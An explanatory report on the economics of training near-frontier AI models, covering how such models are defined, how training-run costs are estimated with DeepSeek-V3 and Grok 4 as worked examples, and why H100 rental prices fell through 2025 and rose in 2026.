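# How falling compute prices change the number of developers able to train near-frontier AI models

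## What it takes to train a near-frontier model, and what "near-frontier" means

Training a large AI model on data takes an enormous amount of arithmetic. Developers do this on thousands of specialised chips, which they buy or rent and run for weeks or months. This computing time, or compute, is the largest expense in AI development. *What you need to know about AI chips* (2026), a guide from the research institute Epoch AI, puts chips and computing time at 54% to 62% of total spending at the leading companies for which a breakdown exists. Developing a leading system from scratch now costs hundreds of millions of dollars, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a review by more than 100 independent experts.

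Cheaper compute should let more organisations train strong models. How many more depends on what counts as strong and on whether chip prices were what kept the others out. Rising prices could likewise reduce the number. The rental price of Nvidia's H100, a standard AI chip of the mid-2020s, fell until late 2025 and then rose in 2026.

### From raw data to a finished model

Near-frontier models are mostly language models, which read and write text and increasingly operate software. Each is a network of adjustable numbers called parameters. In pre-training, the first stage, the developer feeds the network trillions of tokens (words or pieces of words), and an algorithm adjusts the parameters whenever the network predicts the next token badly. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, this takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of chips. Pre-training produces a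 base model, which contains a great deal of knowledge but does not reliably follow instructions.

Post-training makes the base model useful. Developers fine-tune it on examples of good answers and then apply reinforcement learning. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts a task, a program or a person scores the attempt, and the training algorithm makes high-scoring behavior more likely. Until about 2023, developers improved their models mainly by enlarging pre-training. Since then, they have also used far more reinforcement learning. *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models*, from the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, traces this shift. Reinforcement learning adds its own costs because it needs large collections of tasks with automatic scoring. Barber and Denain cite a September 2025 press report that Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, had discussed spending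 over $1 billion on such collections in a year.

The technical report *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes how the Chinese company DeepSeek followed this sequence for DeepSeek-V4-Pro, its largest model of 2026. The company pre-trained the model on 33 trillion tokens. It then used fine-tuning, followed by reinforcement learning, to build separate specialist models for mathematics, coding, software agents and instruction-following, and finally trained a single model to imitate them all. Training a model on the outputs of a stronger one is called distillation, and developers can also do this with another company's model.

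### Counting the compute

The unit of training compute is the FLOP, one arithmetic operation on decimal numbers. A common rule of thumb is that pre-training takes six FLOP per parameter per token, two to make the prediction and four to work out how to adjust the parameters.

Many recent models use a mixture-of-experts design, which changes this calculation. The developer divides much of the network into blocks ("experts"), and a routing step sends each token through only a few of them. Training compute therefore depends on the number of parameters active for each token, which for DeepSeek-V4-Pro is 49 billion out of 1.6 trillion. Training it on 33 trillion tokens takes roughly 6 × 49 billion × 33 trillion ≈ 10²⁵ FLOP. If every parameter were active for every token, the same run would take about 33 times as much compute. The chips must still hold the whole network in memory.

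Developers rent chips by time, so the FLOP total has to become a number of GPU-hours, each being the use of one AI chip for one hour:

GPU-hours = training FLOP ÷ (peak FLOP per second × utilisation × 3,600)

Utilisation is the share of a chip's theoretical peak speed that a training run achieves. It stays well below 100% because chips wait for data, for each other and for repairs. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) assumes 15% to 35% for pre-training on the H800, a version of the H100 with the same peak speed and slower connections. It assumes considerably less for reinforcement learning, where the chips spend much of their time generating attempts at tasks, which leaves more of their capacity idle.

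A training run of DeepSeek-V4-Pro's size would need about 11 million GPU-hours, or 45 days on 10,000 chips, at 25% utilisation of the H800's 16-bit peak of 989 trillion FLOP per second. It would need 18 million GPU-hours at 15% utilisation and 8 million at 35%. Skilled engineers who raise utilisation can therefore cut the cost of a run as much as halving the chip price would.

### Ways to get the chips

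A developer can buy chips and install them in its own data centre, contract with a cloud company for a block of chips over months or years, or rent chips on demand by the hour. Google and Meta own enormous fleets of chips, while OpenAI and Anthropic get virtually all of their capacity from cloud partners, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation*. Smaller companies rent too. Denain and Wu found in company filings that MiniMax, a Chinese developer that listed on the Hong Kong stock exchange in January 2026, uses only cloud services for its research and development, and that its rival Z.ai relies mainly on outside providers.

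When compute prices fall, developers who rent chips on demand benefit immediately, those with rental contracts benefit at renewal, and those who own their chips have already paid and benefit only at their next purchase. But on-demand rental is the hardest way to get thousands of connected chips for two months without interruption, so a developer may not be able to do a large training run at the low hourly price a cloud company advertises.

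### A fixed target and a moving one

The number of developers who can train a near-frontier model after compute prices fall depends on how "near-frontier" is defined.

One option is to define "near-frontier" as matching a fixed capability, such as that of GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023. That target gets easier to reach every year. Lee (2025) calculated, in *Today's largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs each month*, that the largest data centre in the world in December 2025 could complete more than 20 training runs of GPT-4's size in a month. Matching GPT-4 is now weak evidence that a developer is near the frontier.

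The other option is to define "near-frontier" relative to the leader. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) counts a model as near the largest run if its training used more than a tenth as much compute. A base model and its post-trained variants count as one model, though one developer may have several models on the list. Epoch AI estimates that the largest known run, xAI's Grok 4, used about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, which puts the threshold at about 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP. Leading developers rarely publish their compute, so the true threshold may be higher. Frontier training compute is growing about fivefold a year, so the threshold rises at the same rate, and a tenfold gap equals about 17 months of growth.

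A hypothetical example shows how far the two targets can diverge. Five developers each have a fixed budget for one training run, and the price of a GPU-hour drops from $3.00 to $1.50.

| Developer | Budget for one run | GPU-hours at $3.00 | GPU-hours at $1.50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | $900 million | 300 million | 600 million |
| B | $300 million | 100 million | 200 million |
| C | $75 million | 25 million | 50 million |
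| D | $42 million | 14 million | 28 million |
| E | $12 million | 4 million | 8 million |

Suppose "near-frontier" means reaching a fixed capability that takes 20 million GPU-hours to train. Developers A, B and C can afford this before compute prices fall, and D can too afterwards, so the number of developers able to train a near-frontier model rises from three to four. Suppose instead that it means using at least a tenth of the compute in the largest training run. Before prices fall, the largest run uses 300 million GPU-hours, so the threshold is 30 million, which only A and B can afford. Afterwards, A's largest run uses 600 million and the threshold rises to 60 million, which still only A and B can afford.

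A developer with budget *B* can buy *B*/*p* hours of compute at price *p* per hour. To reach a fixed target of *H* hours, it needs *B* ≥ *pH*, so a lower price reduces the budget required. To buy at least a tenth as many hours as a leader with budget *L*, it needs *B*/*p* ≥ (*L*/*p*)/10. Here *p* cancels, so the developer needs at least a tenth of the leader's budget at any price.

The result assumes that A spends its whole budget at either price. If A trained the same model as before and kept the savings, the line would stay at 30 million hours and C would cross it. If A responded to the low price by spending four times as much, even B would fall below the line. Real projections also differ depending on whether the target is fixed or relative to the frontier. In Epoch AI's median scenario, more than 200 models exceed a fixed line of 10²⁶ FLOP by 2030, but only 11 come within a factor of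 ten of the largest run.

"Near-frontier" can also be defined by a lag in months. If the lag is a year, a developer qualifies by matching the leader's model from a year ago. After a sudden fall in compute prices, newcomers train at the new price but only have to match a model trained at the old one. The number of near-frontier developers can therefore rise for about a year, until the models they have to match were also trained at the new price.

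Compute and lag can give different answers about whether a model is near-frontier. DeepSeek-V4-Pro's pre-training took 10²⁵ FLOP, a fiftieth of Grok 4's total. Even with a generous allowance for post-training, the model probably falls below the compute threshold, yet *DeepSeek-V4* estimates that its reasoning lags the frontier by three to six months. The developer has an interest in a low figure, and the estimate relies on standard benchmarks, but it would have to be far too low for the model to be more than a year behind. Capability is the better test because it is what users and governments care about. A near-frontier model is therefore one that matches the general capability of the best models from no more than about a year earlier. Where only compute data exist, a training run at least a tenth the size of the largest to date has to serve as a proxy.

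### Affording a run, carrying it out, choosing to do it

Unlike the invented developers, who differed only in money, real developers can have enough money to train a near-frontier model but lack the ability. Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023) treat compute as the main source of performance in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, but they caution that access to large amounts of it does not guarantee a powerful model. Training at scale is demanding because the team has to keep thousands of chips working in step, prepare the data and know which training methods hold up at scale.

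Grok 4 may show that compute alone is not enough to train a leading model. According to Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, xAI pre-trained it on more data than any earlier model had used, but evaluators did not find it markedly better than smaller rivals. Some observers suspect that Grok 4 lacked algorithmic improvements that other laboratories had made. They are guessing from outside the company, but a shortage of chips does not easily explain such a weak result from so large a training run.

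Other organisations could train a near-frontier model but may choose not to. Epoch AI counts Microsoft, Nvidia and ByteDance among the developers known to have enough hardware for large-scale training, but having the hardware doesn't mean a company will try to match the best models. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) raises the possibility that some Chinese companies are aiming for models that are somewhat weaker and much cheaper to run. Falling compute prices have an uncertain effect on such choices. They make training cheaper, but they also make it cheaper to run an open-weight model (one whose trained parameters anyone can download), which gives companies less reason to train their own.

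### Who the developers are at the end of 2026

Five leading laboratories are set apart by their compute: OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic, Meta Superintelligence Labs and SpaceXAI, the successor to xAI. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) puts each at between 0.6 and 1.7 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, and their compute has grown since. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*. Second-tier developers train their own large models from scratch with roughly a tenth or less of a leading laboratory's compute budget. They include DeepSeek, Moonshot, MiniMax and Z.ai in China and Mistral in France, and most of them release open-weight models. Epoch AI reports that Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute in 2025 as MiniMax and Z.ai together. State-backed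 builders, such as the Swiss universities behind the model Apertus, train on chips that a government has paid for. Non-profit institutes such as the Allen Institute for AI, which makes the Olmo models, have even smaller budgets and publish their data and methods along with the parameters. These groups overlap, since a private company may train on subsidised chips. Epoch AI estimates that the five leading laboratories together probably used less than half of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025.

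### From the price of a chip-hour to a number of developers

Pilz and colleagues divide the link between money and performance into two steps. The price and speed of chips determine how much compute a developer gets for its money, and algorithmic efficiency, meaning how little compute a given capability requires, determines how much performance it gets from that compute. A fall in rental prices changes only how much compute the money buys.

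A fall in compute prices affects the number of developers by lowering the total cost of a training programme. The price of a chip-hour multiplied by the hours needed gives the cost of the final training run, which produces the released model. The programme cost also includes experiments, failed runs, data and staff. If compute makes up 54% to 62% of all spending, as at the leading companies (whose totals include the cost of serving users), halving its price cuts the total by 27% to 31%. The price fall adds a developer only if a company, government or donor with the skill and desire to train a model is prepared to spend an amount between the old programme cost and the new one.

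## From the price of a chip-hour to the cost of a training run

The cost of a training run is the number of GPU-hours it takes, multiplied by the price of each hour:

cost = training FLOP ÷ (peak FLOP per second × utilisation × 3,600) × price per GPU-hour

For pre-training, the FLOP total is about 6 × active parameters × training tokens. Outsiders know some of these terms much better than others.

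### How far off each term can be

Training FLOP is easy to calculate when a developer publishes the size of its model and the amount of training data. When the developer publishes neither, analysts have to infer it from other evidence. Epoch AI estimates the compute used to train some closed models from their benchmark scores. In tests on models with known compute, its estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average. Sometimes the only evidence is a remark about cost. Anthropic's comments suggest that Claude 3.7 Sonnet cost a few tens of millions of dollars to train, from which Epoch AI derives a ninefold range of 1.1 × 10²⁵ to 1.0 × 10²⁶ FLOP.

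A chip's published peak speed depends on the number format, because chips work faster on less precise numbers. Switching from 16-bit to 8-bit arithmetic doubles the peak in theory, so an analyst who assumes the wrong format can be off by a factor of up to two.

Developers rarely publish utilisation, and estimates for reinforcement learning are especially uncertain. Denain and Wu give 5% to 20% in the main text of their article and 1% to 10% in its appendix. At 5% utilisation, the same computation takes five times as many chip-hours as at 25%. As developers do more reinforcement learning, cost estimates that treat every FLOP as pre-training will be too low.

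Denain and Wu assume a GPU-hour price of $1.50 to $3.00 and pre-training utilisation of 15% to 35%. Together, these ranges make the highest cost estimate almost five times the lowest, even when the FLOP total is certain.

### DeepSeek-V3 as a worked example

DeepSeek released DeepSeek-V3 in December 2024, and the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) gives nearly every term of the formula. The model has 671 billion parameters, of which 37 billion are active for each token, and DeepSeek trained it on 14.8 trillion tokens. Pre-training therefore took about 6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion ≈ 3.29 × 10²⁴ FLOP, a third of the figure for DeepSeek-V4-Pro.

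DeepSeek used 2.664 million H800-hours for pre-training, 119,000 to extend the length of text the model can handle, and 5,000 for post-training, for a total of 2.788 million. The company had a cluster of 2,048 chips, so pre-training lasted about 54 days. At an assumed rental price of $2 per chip-hour, the whole run would cost $5.576 million.

The published hours also reveal how fast the chips worked:

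3.29 × 10²⁴ FLOP ÷ (2.664 million hours × 3,600) ≈ 343 trillion FLOP per second per chip

Each chip delivered 343 trillion operations per second, which is 35% of the H800's 16-bit peak of 989 trillion. But DeepSeek did most of the heavy arithmetic in 8-bit format, which has a higher peak. Utilisation is 23% if the 8-bit peak is 1,513 trillion, the figure Denain and Wu use, and 17% if it is exactly twice the 16-bit peak. The choice of peak doesn't affect the cost of the run, which depends on the rate the chips actually delivered.

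If DeepSeek had published only the model's size and training data, an outsider using Denain and Wu's ranges could have estimated the cost of pre-training at between $4 million (35% utilisation, $1.50 per chip-hour) and $18 million (15% utilisation, $3.00 per chip-hour). Because DeepSeek also published the chip-hours used, only the hourly price is uncertain. The complete run would cost $22.3 million at $8 per chip-hour, $6.6 million at $2.35 and $4.7 million at $1.70.

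DeepSeek's reported GPU-hours look ordinary for a model of this kind, although some observers doubted its numbers, as *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (2025) notes. *LLM Architecture, Scaling Laws, and Economics* (2025) applies general formulas to the model's dimensions and arrives at 2.9 × 10²⁴ FLOP and about 2.5 million GPU-hours, within about a tenth of the reported total. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B took 30.84 million H100-hours, eleven times as many as DeepSeek reported, and Epoch AI puts its training compute at 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP, nearly twelve times as much as DeepSeek-V3's. Meta's chips therefore delivered about 342 trillion FLOP per second each, almost exactly the speed of DeepSeek's. Both comparisons take the model's published dimensions on trust, so neither is an audit. But they suggest that DeepSeek saved money mainly by doing less arithmetic, since DeepSeek-V3 uses 37 billion parameters for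 every token, while Llama 3.1 405B uses all 405 billion.

### What the $5.6 million leaves out

DeepSeek states that its $5.576 million figure excludes "prior research and ablation experiments on architectures, algorithms, or data." An ablation experiment removes or changes one part of a design to measure what that part contributes. The figure also excludes staff pay, and it is based on an assumed rental price of $2 per chip-hour, not on what DeepSeek paid for its cluster.

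At $2 an hour, V3's 5,000 hours of post-training cost only $10,000. But V3's total excludes the hours that went into the R1-series model from which DeepSeek distilled some of V3's reasoning ability. Reinforcement learning on a larger scale costs far more. The Chinese developer MiniMax used about 258,000 H800-hours, or $0.53 million, to train its M1 model with reinforcement learning, according to figures collected in *Buy versus Build an LLM* (2026).

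Many readers nevertheless took $5.6 million as the price of building a competitive model. *LLMs4All* (2025), a survey of language models across academic fields, compares it with $50 million to $100 million for GPT-4 and calls DeepSeek-V3 significantly more cost-efficient. *Challenges and Applications of Large Language Models* (2025) compares it with about $100 million for GPT-4o. Such comparisons mean little unless both figures cover the same costs. Some people have instead wrongly treated the figure as a rumour. *DeepResearchEval* (2026), a study of automated research tools, includes a case where an AI fact-checker called the $5.6 million a community estimate that DeepSeek's paper does not report.

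A fairer comparison uses rental prices for both models. On that basis, Stanford University's 2024 AI Index put GPT-4's final run at over $78 million, according to the chart publisher Voronoi, or 14 times DeepSeek's figure. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-4 took 2.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP, which is 6.4 times as much arithmetic as DeepSeek-V3. Newer chips and cheaper rent lowered the cost per FLOP, which explains the remaining factor of about 2.2. So most of the saving came from better model design, and the rest from cheaper compute.

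### Three ways to cost the same run

The $78 million figure for GPT-4 is one of several defensible estimates of its training cost. *The Rising Costs of Training Frontier AI Models* (Cottier, Rahman et al., 2024) estimates the cost of frontier models in three ways. It defines a frontier model as one that was among the ten most compute-intensive at its release.

Their preferred method charges the run for the value that the hardware loses while training is under way, plus electricity. They start from the purchase price of the chips, servers and network, and assume that hardware keeps about 72% of its value after each year because newer chips offer more performance for the money. The hardware cost is then approximately:

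amortised cost ≈ value per chip at the start × chip-hours ÷ 8,760 × 0.32

At the start of the run, the hardware loses value at a yearly rate of 0.32. If a chip and its share of the server and network are worth $30,000, spreading that loss over the 8,760 hours in a year gives a cost of about $1.10 per chip-hour before electricity. By this method, GPT-4's final run cost $40 million.

The rental method multiplies chip-hours by a cloud company's price per chip-hour. When Cottier and colleagues asked cloud companies for quotes, the quotes were sometimes well below the listed prices. They therefore used the price for a three-year commitment wherever they could, even though a developer might need the chips for less time.

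Estimates based on rental prices were about twice as high on average as those based on owning the chips. Cottier and colleagues think the rental figure overstates what leading developers pay, because those companies usually own their chips or negotiate private contracts. But rental prices also cover the cloud company's profit and its spending on buildings and maintenance, which the ownership method leaves out. A newcomer without its own data centre has to pay these charges, so the rental figure is usually the better guide to the cost of entry.

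The third method covers the whole development of a model. Cottier and colleagues applied it to GPT-3, GPT-4, Google's Gemini Ultra and Meta's OPT-175B. They multiplied the compute of the final run by 1.2 to 4 to allow for experiments, failed attempts and fine-tuning, then added the pay of research staff. The table shows the breakdown. The chip share in the last column is the hardware total (47% to 64%) minus servers and interconnect, the equipment that links servers together.

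| Component | Average share of the final run's hardware and energy cost | Share of full development cost, four models |
|---|---|---|
| AI chips | 44% | roughly 23–29% |
| Other server parts | 29% | 15–22% |
| Interconnect | 17% | 9–13% |
| Energy | 9% | 2–6% |
| Research staff, including shares in the company | not counted | 29–49% |

A fall in the purchase price of chips therefore cuts the cost of a training run by much less than the same percentage fall in the rental price. Halving the purchase price of chips alone would cut the hardware and energy bill by 22%, while halving the rental price would cut the rental bill by 50%.

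All these estimates are rough. Cottier and colleagues consider their ownership figures accurate to within a factor of three or four for models trained on GPUs, and within a factor of five for models trained on Google's own chips, which are not for sale. They could check very few estimates against what developers actually paid. Meta reported paying $2,500 an hour for 793.5 hours to train OPT-175B, or $1.98 million. The rental method gave $1.5 million and the ownership method $0.7 million.

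For a developer that has to buy its hardware, the up-front cost is far higher than any of these figures. Cottier and colleagues estimate that the hardware used to train GPT-4 cost $800 million to acquire, twenty times the amortised cost of the run. An established company can spread that sum over many models and years of serving customers, but a newcomer planning a single model has to find someone who will rent it a large cluster for a few months.

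The growth rate of costs is more certain than their level, because both ways of costing the final run give nearly the same rate. The team's summary, *How much does it cost to train frontier AI models?* (2024), estimates that the amortised cost of frontier runs has risen 2.4-fold a year since 2016, with a 95% interval of 2.0 to 3.1. At that rate, starting from GPT-4's $40 million in March 2023, the most expensive run would cost about $1 billion by the start of 2027. Training compute grew about fivefold a year over an overlapping period, which suggests that the amount of training compute a dollar buys has roughly doubled each year.

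### Grok 4 and the missing figures for 2026

The most expensive training run with a documented estimate is that of xAI's Grok 4, released in July 2025. Epoch AI estimates that it took 246 million H100-hours and cost $490 million. Multiplying the hours by an assumed rent of $1.90 to $2.20 per hour gives about that cost, and so does adding depreciation to the cost of 310 gigawatt-hours of electricity. The twofold gap between renting and owning does not appear here, perhaps because rents had fallen close to the cost of ownership by then. Both calculations use the same estimate of hours, so their agreement is not evidence that the estimate is right.

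The estimate of 246 million H100-hours is hard to reconcile with Epoch AI's estimate that training took 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. Together they imply that the chips ran at 57% of their 16-bit peak, far above the 35% that DeepSeek and Meta achieved. Perhaps xAI used 8-bit arithmetic for much of the run, or one of the two estimates is wrong. At 35% utilisation, the same compute would take about 400 million hours and cost $800 million at $2 an hour. Epoch AI cautions that its inputs rest largely on vague public statements by xAI. Its estimate of the run's emissions, about 150,000 tons of carbon dioxide, is about twice the 72,816 tons given in Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026).

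No cost estimate with a documented method exists for the closed frontier models of 2026, such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1. In September 2026 Epoch AI still listed Grok 4 as the largest known run. Poleg's *The price of the frontier* finds that the cost of the most expensive run in Epoch AI's database rose roughly tenfold between GPT-4 and July 2026. Growth of 2.4-fold a year would have produced an eighteenfold rise over that period. Either costs have grown more slowly or the most expensive runs are missing from the database, and outsiders cannot tell which.

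OpenAI disclosed only that it trained GPT-6 Astra on more than 100,000 GPUs at its Stargate site in Texas. According to the Vietnamese news site Soha in *CEO NVIDIA Jensen Huang chúc mừng OpenAI, nói AGI đã đến*, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, added that the GPUs were Grace Blackwell systems, a newer and faster generation than the H100. The Argentine news site Infobae reports a cost of $500 million to $1 billion in *OpenAI entrenó GPT-6 Astra con 100.000 GPUs* (2026). That range follows from running 100,000 GPUs for 90 to 120 days at $2.50 to $3.50 per GPU-hour. Infobae names neither the estimator nor a source for the duration, so the range only illustrates what such a run might cost.

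Grok 4 therefore has to be the reference point for 2026. The table shows the recalculated costs of three known training runs and of a run using a tenth of Grok 4's compute, which is roughly the threshold for a near-frontier model.

| Run | GPU-hours | At $8.00 | At $2.35 | At $2.00 | At $1.70 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 2.8 million | $22 million | $6.6 million | $5.6 million | $4.7 million |
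| A tenth of Grok 4 | 24.6 million | $197 million | $58 million | $49 million | $42 million |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 30.8 million | $247 million | $72 million | $62 million | $52 million |
| Grok 4 | 246 million | $1,970 million | $578 million | $492 million | $418 million |

At $2 an hour, a run at the threshold costs about $49 million, or $80 million if the chips reach only 35% utilisation.

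## Why H100 rental prices fell until 2025 and rose in 2026

The $1.70 and $2.35 in that table are hourly prices for an H100 on a one-year contract. *The Great GPU Shortage* (2026), a report from the chip research firm SemiAnalysis, gives $1.70 as the low in October 2025 and $2.35 as the price in March 2026. Before that rise, the price had been falling for more than two years.

Cloud companies charge different prices for renting an H100 on demand, on a longer contract, or as spot capacity, which is cheaper because the provider can take the chip back at short notice. They usually advertise the on-demand price and negotiate larger contracts privately.

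The table uses the price history in SemiAnalysis' *GPU Spot-Contract Composite Index methodology*. The composite index is a weighted mean of prices across the whole rental market, with the most weight on hyperscalers (large general-purpose cloud companies such as Amazon and Microsoft) and less on neoclouds (smaller companies that specialise in renting out AI chips). The contract prices come from a monthly survey of more than 100 buyers and sellers. Each range excludes the lowest and highest quarters of the answers, and $1.70 and $2.35 are the midpoints of these ranges.

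| Period | Composite index | On demand | One-year contract | Midpoint of contract range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First half of 2023 | – | – | $2.70–3.40 | $3.05 |
| Second half of 2023 | $6.62 | – | $2.65–3.30 | $2.98 |
| Second quarter of 2024 | $4.77 | $3.90 | $2.20–2.50 | $2.35 |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | $3.91 | $2.85–3.15 | $1.90–2.10 | $2.00 |
| Second quarter of 2025 | $3.34 | $2.50–3.00 | $1.80–2.10 | $1.95 |
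| October 2025 | $2.84 | $2.20–3.00 | $1.45–1.95 | $1.70 |
| January 2026 | $2.82 | $2.20–3.00 | $1.50–2.05 | $1.78 |
| March 2026 | $2.80 | sold out | $2.00–2.70 | $2.35 |
| April 2026 | – | sold out | $2.10–2.70 | $2.40 |

### The fall, 2023 to 2025

During the shortage of 2023, a developer with a one-year contract paid about $3 an hour for an H100. People often give the price as $8, which someone who needed a few chips immediately may well have paid, but no figure in SemiAnalysis's price history is that high. By October 2025, the one-year contract price had fallen by 44%, whereas the drop measured from $8 was 79%. A training run with a tenth of Grok 4's compute would have cost about $75 million at the contract price of early 2023, compared with $197 million at $8.

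The composite index fell 57% between late 2023 and October 2025, faster than contract prices. Part of that drop came between the second quarter of 2025 and July, when the composite lost a sixth of its value while the midpoint of the contract range fell only 5%. Hyperscalers have the most weight in the composite, so cuts to their prices are the most likely explanation.

Prices fell for so long mainly because H100s were plentiful. Cloud companies had bought large numbers of them, and according to SemiAnalysis, they had far more available until late 2025 than they did afterwards, while demand was only beginning to accelerate. Several neoclouds would compete for the same customer. An owner has already paid for its chips and earns nothing when they sit idle, so it gains by accepting almost any rent that covers the cost of running them.

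Nvidia's next generation of chips, Blackwell, also pushed prices down. Blackwell chips (the B200, the B300 and their variants) do the same computation at a much lower cost than Hopper chips, which include the H100 and H200. H100 owners therefore wanted to rent out their chips before Blackwell became widely available, and most observers expected Hopper rents to drop considerably once it did.

Developers that have reserved more chips than they need can also lower prices by subletting them, which puts them in competition with the cloud companies. How much this lowered prices in 2024 and 2025 is unclear, though SemiAnalysis describes renters dividing up and subletting their clusters in early 2026, when chips were scarce and subletting was profitable.

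### The rise of 2026

Hopper rental prices did not slump as expected, because demand for H100s held firm in late 2025 and then jumped. SemiAnalysis attributes the jump to open-weight models, image and video generation, and above all software agents, which work through long, multi-step tasks and use far more computation than a chatbot. Anthropic's annualised revenue, for example, rose from $9 billion at the end of 2025 to more than $25 billion about a quarter later.

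Supply tightened at the same time. By early 2026, contract prices for some types of memory chips were four to five times those of a year before. Server makers raised prices by more than the extra cost of the memory, and some cloud companies postponed or abandoned new installations because the expected returns had shrunk. The leading laboratories also renewed their leases on old H100 and H200 clusters, so those chips never came back on the market.

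By March, SemiAnalysis found it nearly impossible to rent H100s, H200s or B200s for any length of time. When it asked providers for as few as 64 Hopper chips, half had none left, and customers had already booked all the capacity due to come online before August or September. Some customers were renewing H100 leases at the rate they had agreed two or three years earlier. The newer Blackwell chips had not made H100s obsolete, partly because H100s could still offer the best value for training.

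SemiAnalysis sells price data and helps to arrange rentals, so it has some financial interest in an active market. But other sources also show prices rising. Nebius, a large neocloud, raised its on-demand price for an H100 from $3.85 to $4.50 on 1 October 2026, and its price for a B300 from $7.85 to $9.50 (Asianet Newsable, 2026). The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz (a16z) found, using data from the price tracker Ornn, that H100 rents had risen 35% between January and October. Rents for the newer H200 and B200 had more than doubled, and even the six-year-old A100 cost more than at the start of the year.

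Customers on longer contracts paid the higher prices when they renewed. An executive at Neysa, an Indian AI cloud company, says in Mint's *Indian AI startups face margin squeeze* that customers renewing one-year H100 contracts were paying 50% to 70% more by December. New customers were signing for at least three years to protect themselves against further increases, whereas two years earlier most of Neysa's clients had wanted contracts of six to twelve months.

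### Why the price series disagree

SemiAnalysis's two price series diverged in early 2026. Between October 2025 and March 2026, the one-year contract price rose 38%, while the composite slipped from $2.84 to $2.80. The composite mixes survey answers about contracts with prices collected from cloud companies, and SemiAnalysis notes that posted prices often adjust only after the contract market has moved. That lag may explain the gap, although SemiAnalysis chooses sources whose prices tend to move with the market. On-demand prices are especially slow to adjust because providers seldom change them. When demand rises, the chips sell out first and the price rises later, if at all. A developer looking only at the composite in March would not have known that there was almost nothing left to rent.

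Ornn's H100 prices moved in the opposite direction to SemiAnalysis's contract prices. iXBT's *ИИ возвращает в строй старые видеокарты Nvidia* (2026), an article on a Russian technology site, reports that Ornn's price fell to about 23% below its January level in the first quarter and began to climb only in May. Ornn tracks completed rentals, at least some of them hourly, and hourly customers differ from those who sign for a year. That probably explains some of the gap, but not why short-term rents would fall just as SemiAnalysis found on-demand chips sold out. Perhaps the few deals that were still made were for small or poorly connected groups of chips.

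Asianet Newsable reports that a16z found a 35% rise in H100 rents since January, but iXBT gives 54% from the same data. The 35% figure is safer, because iXBT seems to have mistaken a different a16z comparison for the change since January. In that comparison, a16z found that current rents were 9% to 143% higher than they would have been if each chip had lost value steadily over six years. The increases iXBT lists for the five chips span exactly the same range.

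Advertised prices can be higher or lower than what customers pay. In mid-October, an index of completed H100 rentals at neoclouds stood at $2.74 an hour, about a fifth below the $3.53 median of 36 advertised prices, according to EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026). For the H200, advertised prices were lower than transaction prices. Sarı's *Cloud GPU Rental Price Index* (2026) found a median advertised price of $4.61 in early November, and later that month Ornn put actual deals at $6.53. Providers may advertise a low price when they have no chips left to rent, and Sarı could confirm that chips were available for only 30% of H100 listings.

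A median of advertised prices can also change when no provider has changed its price. Sarı takes the median of each month's listings. Suppose five providers advertise an H100 at $2, $3, $4, $5 and $6. The median is $4, but if the two cheapest providers sell out and withdraw their listings, it rises to $5. The listings also cover very different services. On a single day, H200 prices ranged from $2.09 at a small provider to $13.78 at Microsoft.

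Two indexes can give very different prices for the same chip in the same week. In late November 2026, the B300 was $7.19 an hour on one index and $10.85 on another. Platts, an agency known for its oil and gas prices, began publishing daily prices for four Nvidia chips on 4 December. These may in time provide a common reference, but for now they cover only on-demand and interruptible rentals from neoclouds, as Interfax's *Platts начнет публиковать индикаторы стоимости вычислительных мощностей для ИИ* notes, and the great majority of deals are private.

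### After the October sell-off

Shares in cloud companies fell sharply in October 2026 as investors began to doubt that heavy spending on AI would pay off. H100 rental prices did not fall immediately, and in mid-October the index of completed rentals was still 4.6% higher than 30 days earlier.

Rents for newer chips fell in November. Ornn's price for the B300 dropped 24% from its mid-October peak, and its H200 price dropped 16% from its early-November peak, according to Parekh (2026), in *AI: SpaceX, the First Canary in the AI Chip Rental Mine*. SemiAnalysis found that contract prices for the B300 and its variant the GB300 fell 10% in the month. One unnamed executive claimed that multi-year rents for some of Nvidia's most advanced chips had dropped by 30% to 40% within weeks, according to *AI算力市場變天？*, a summary by Taiwan's NOWnews of reporting by The Information. The head of the AI company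 Featherless said in the same report that he had just leased two types of Blackwell chip for three to five years at up to 20% below the October average.

Prices fell partly because Asian data centres that had counted on Chinese customers began offering their capacity to American ones, as The Business Times' *Asia data centres sound out US clients to replace China demand* describes. They did so after the US government tightened its rules on chip exports to Southeast Asia and announced curbs on data centres that give Chinese companies remote access to restricted chips. SpaceX, which rents out much of the computing capacity it has built for AI, also cut its price for small clusters of Blackwell chips from about $15 an hour to between $10 and $12. It began offering, at about $5 an hour, some 50,000 H200s that Anthropic reportedly no longer wanted, according to Sen's *Elon Musk's SpaceX Slashes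 Nvidia Blackwell GPU Rental Rates*.

Some developers had rented more servers than they needed. The Information's *Some AI Developers Are Renting Out Servers They Don't Need* reports that, according to brokers, AI start-ups were quietly looking for others to take over their servers. At one trading event for chip contracts, 59% of participants had come to sell and 23% to buy.

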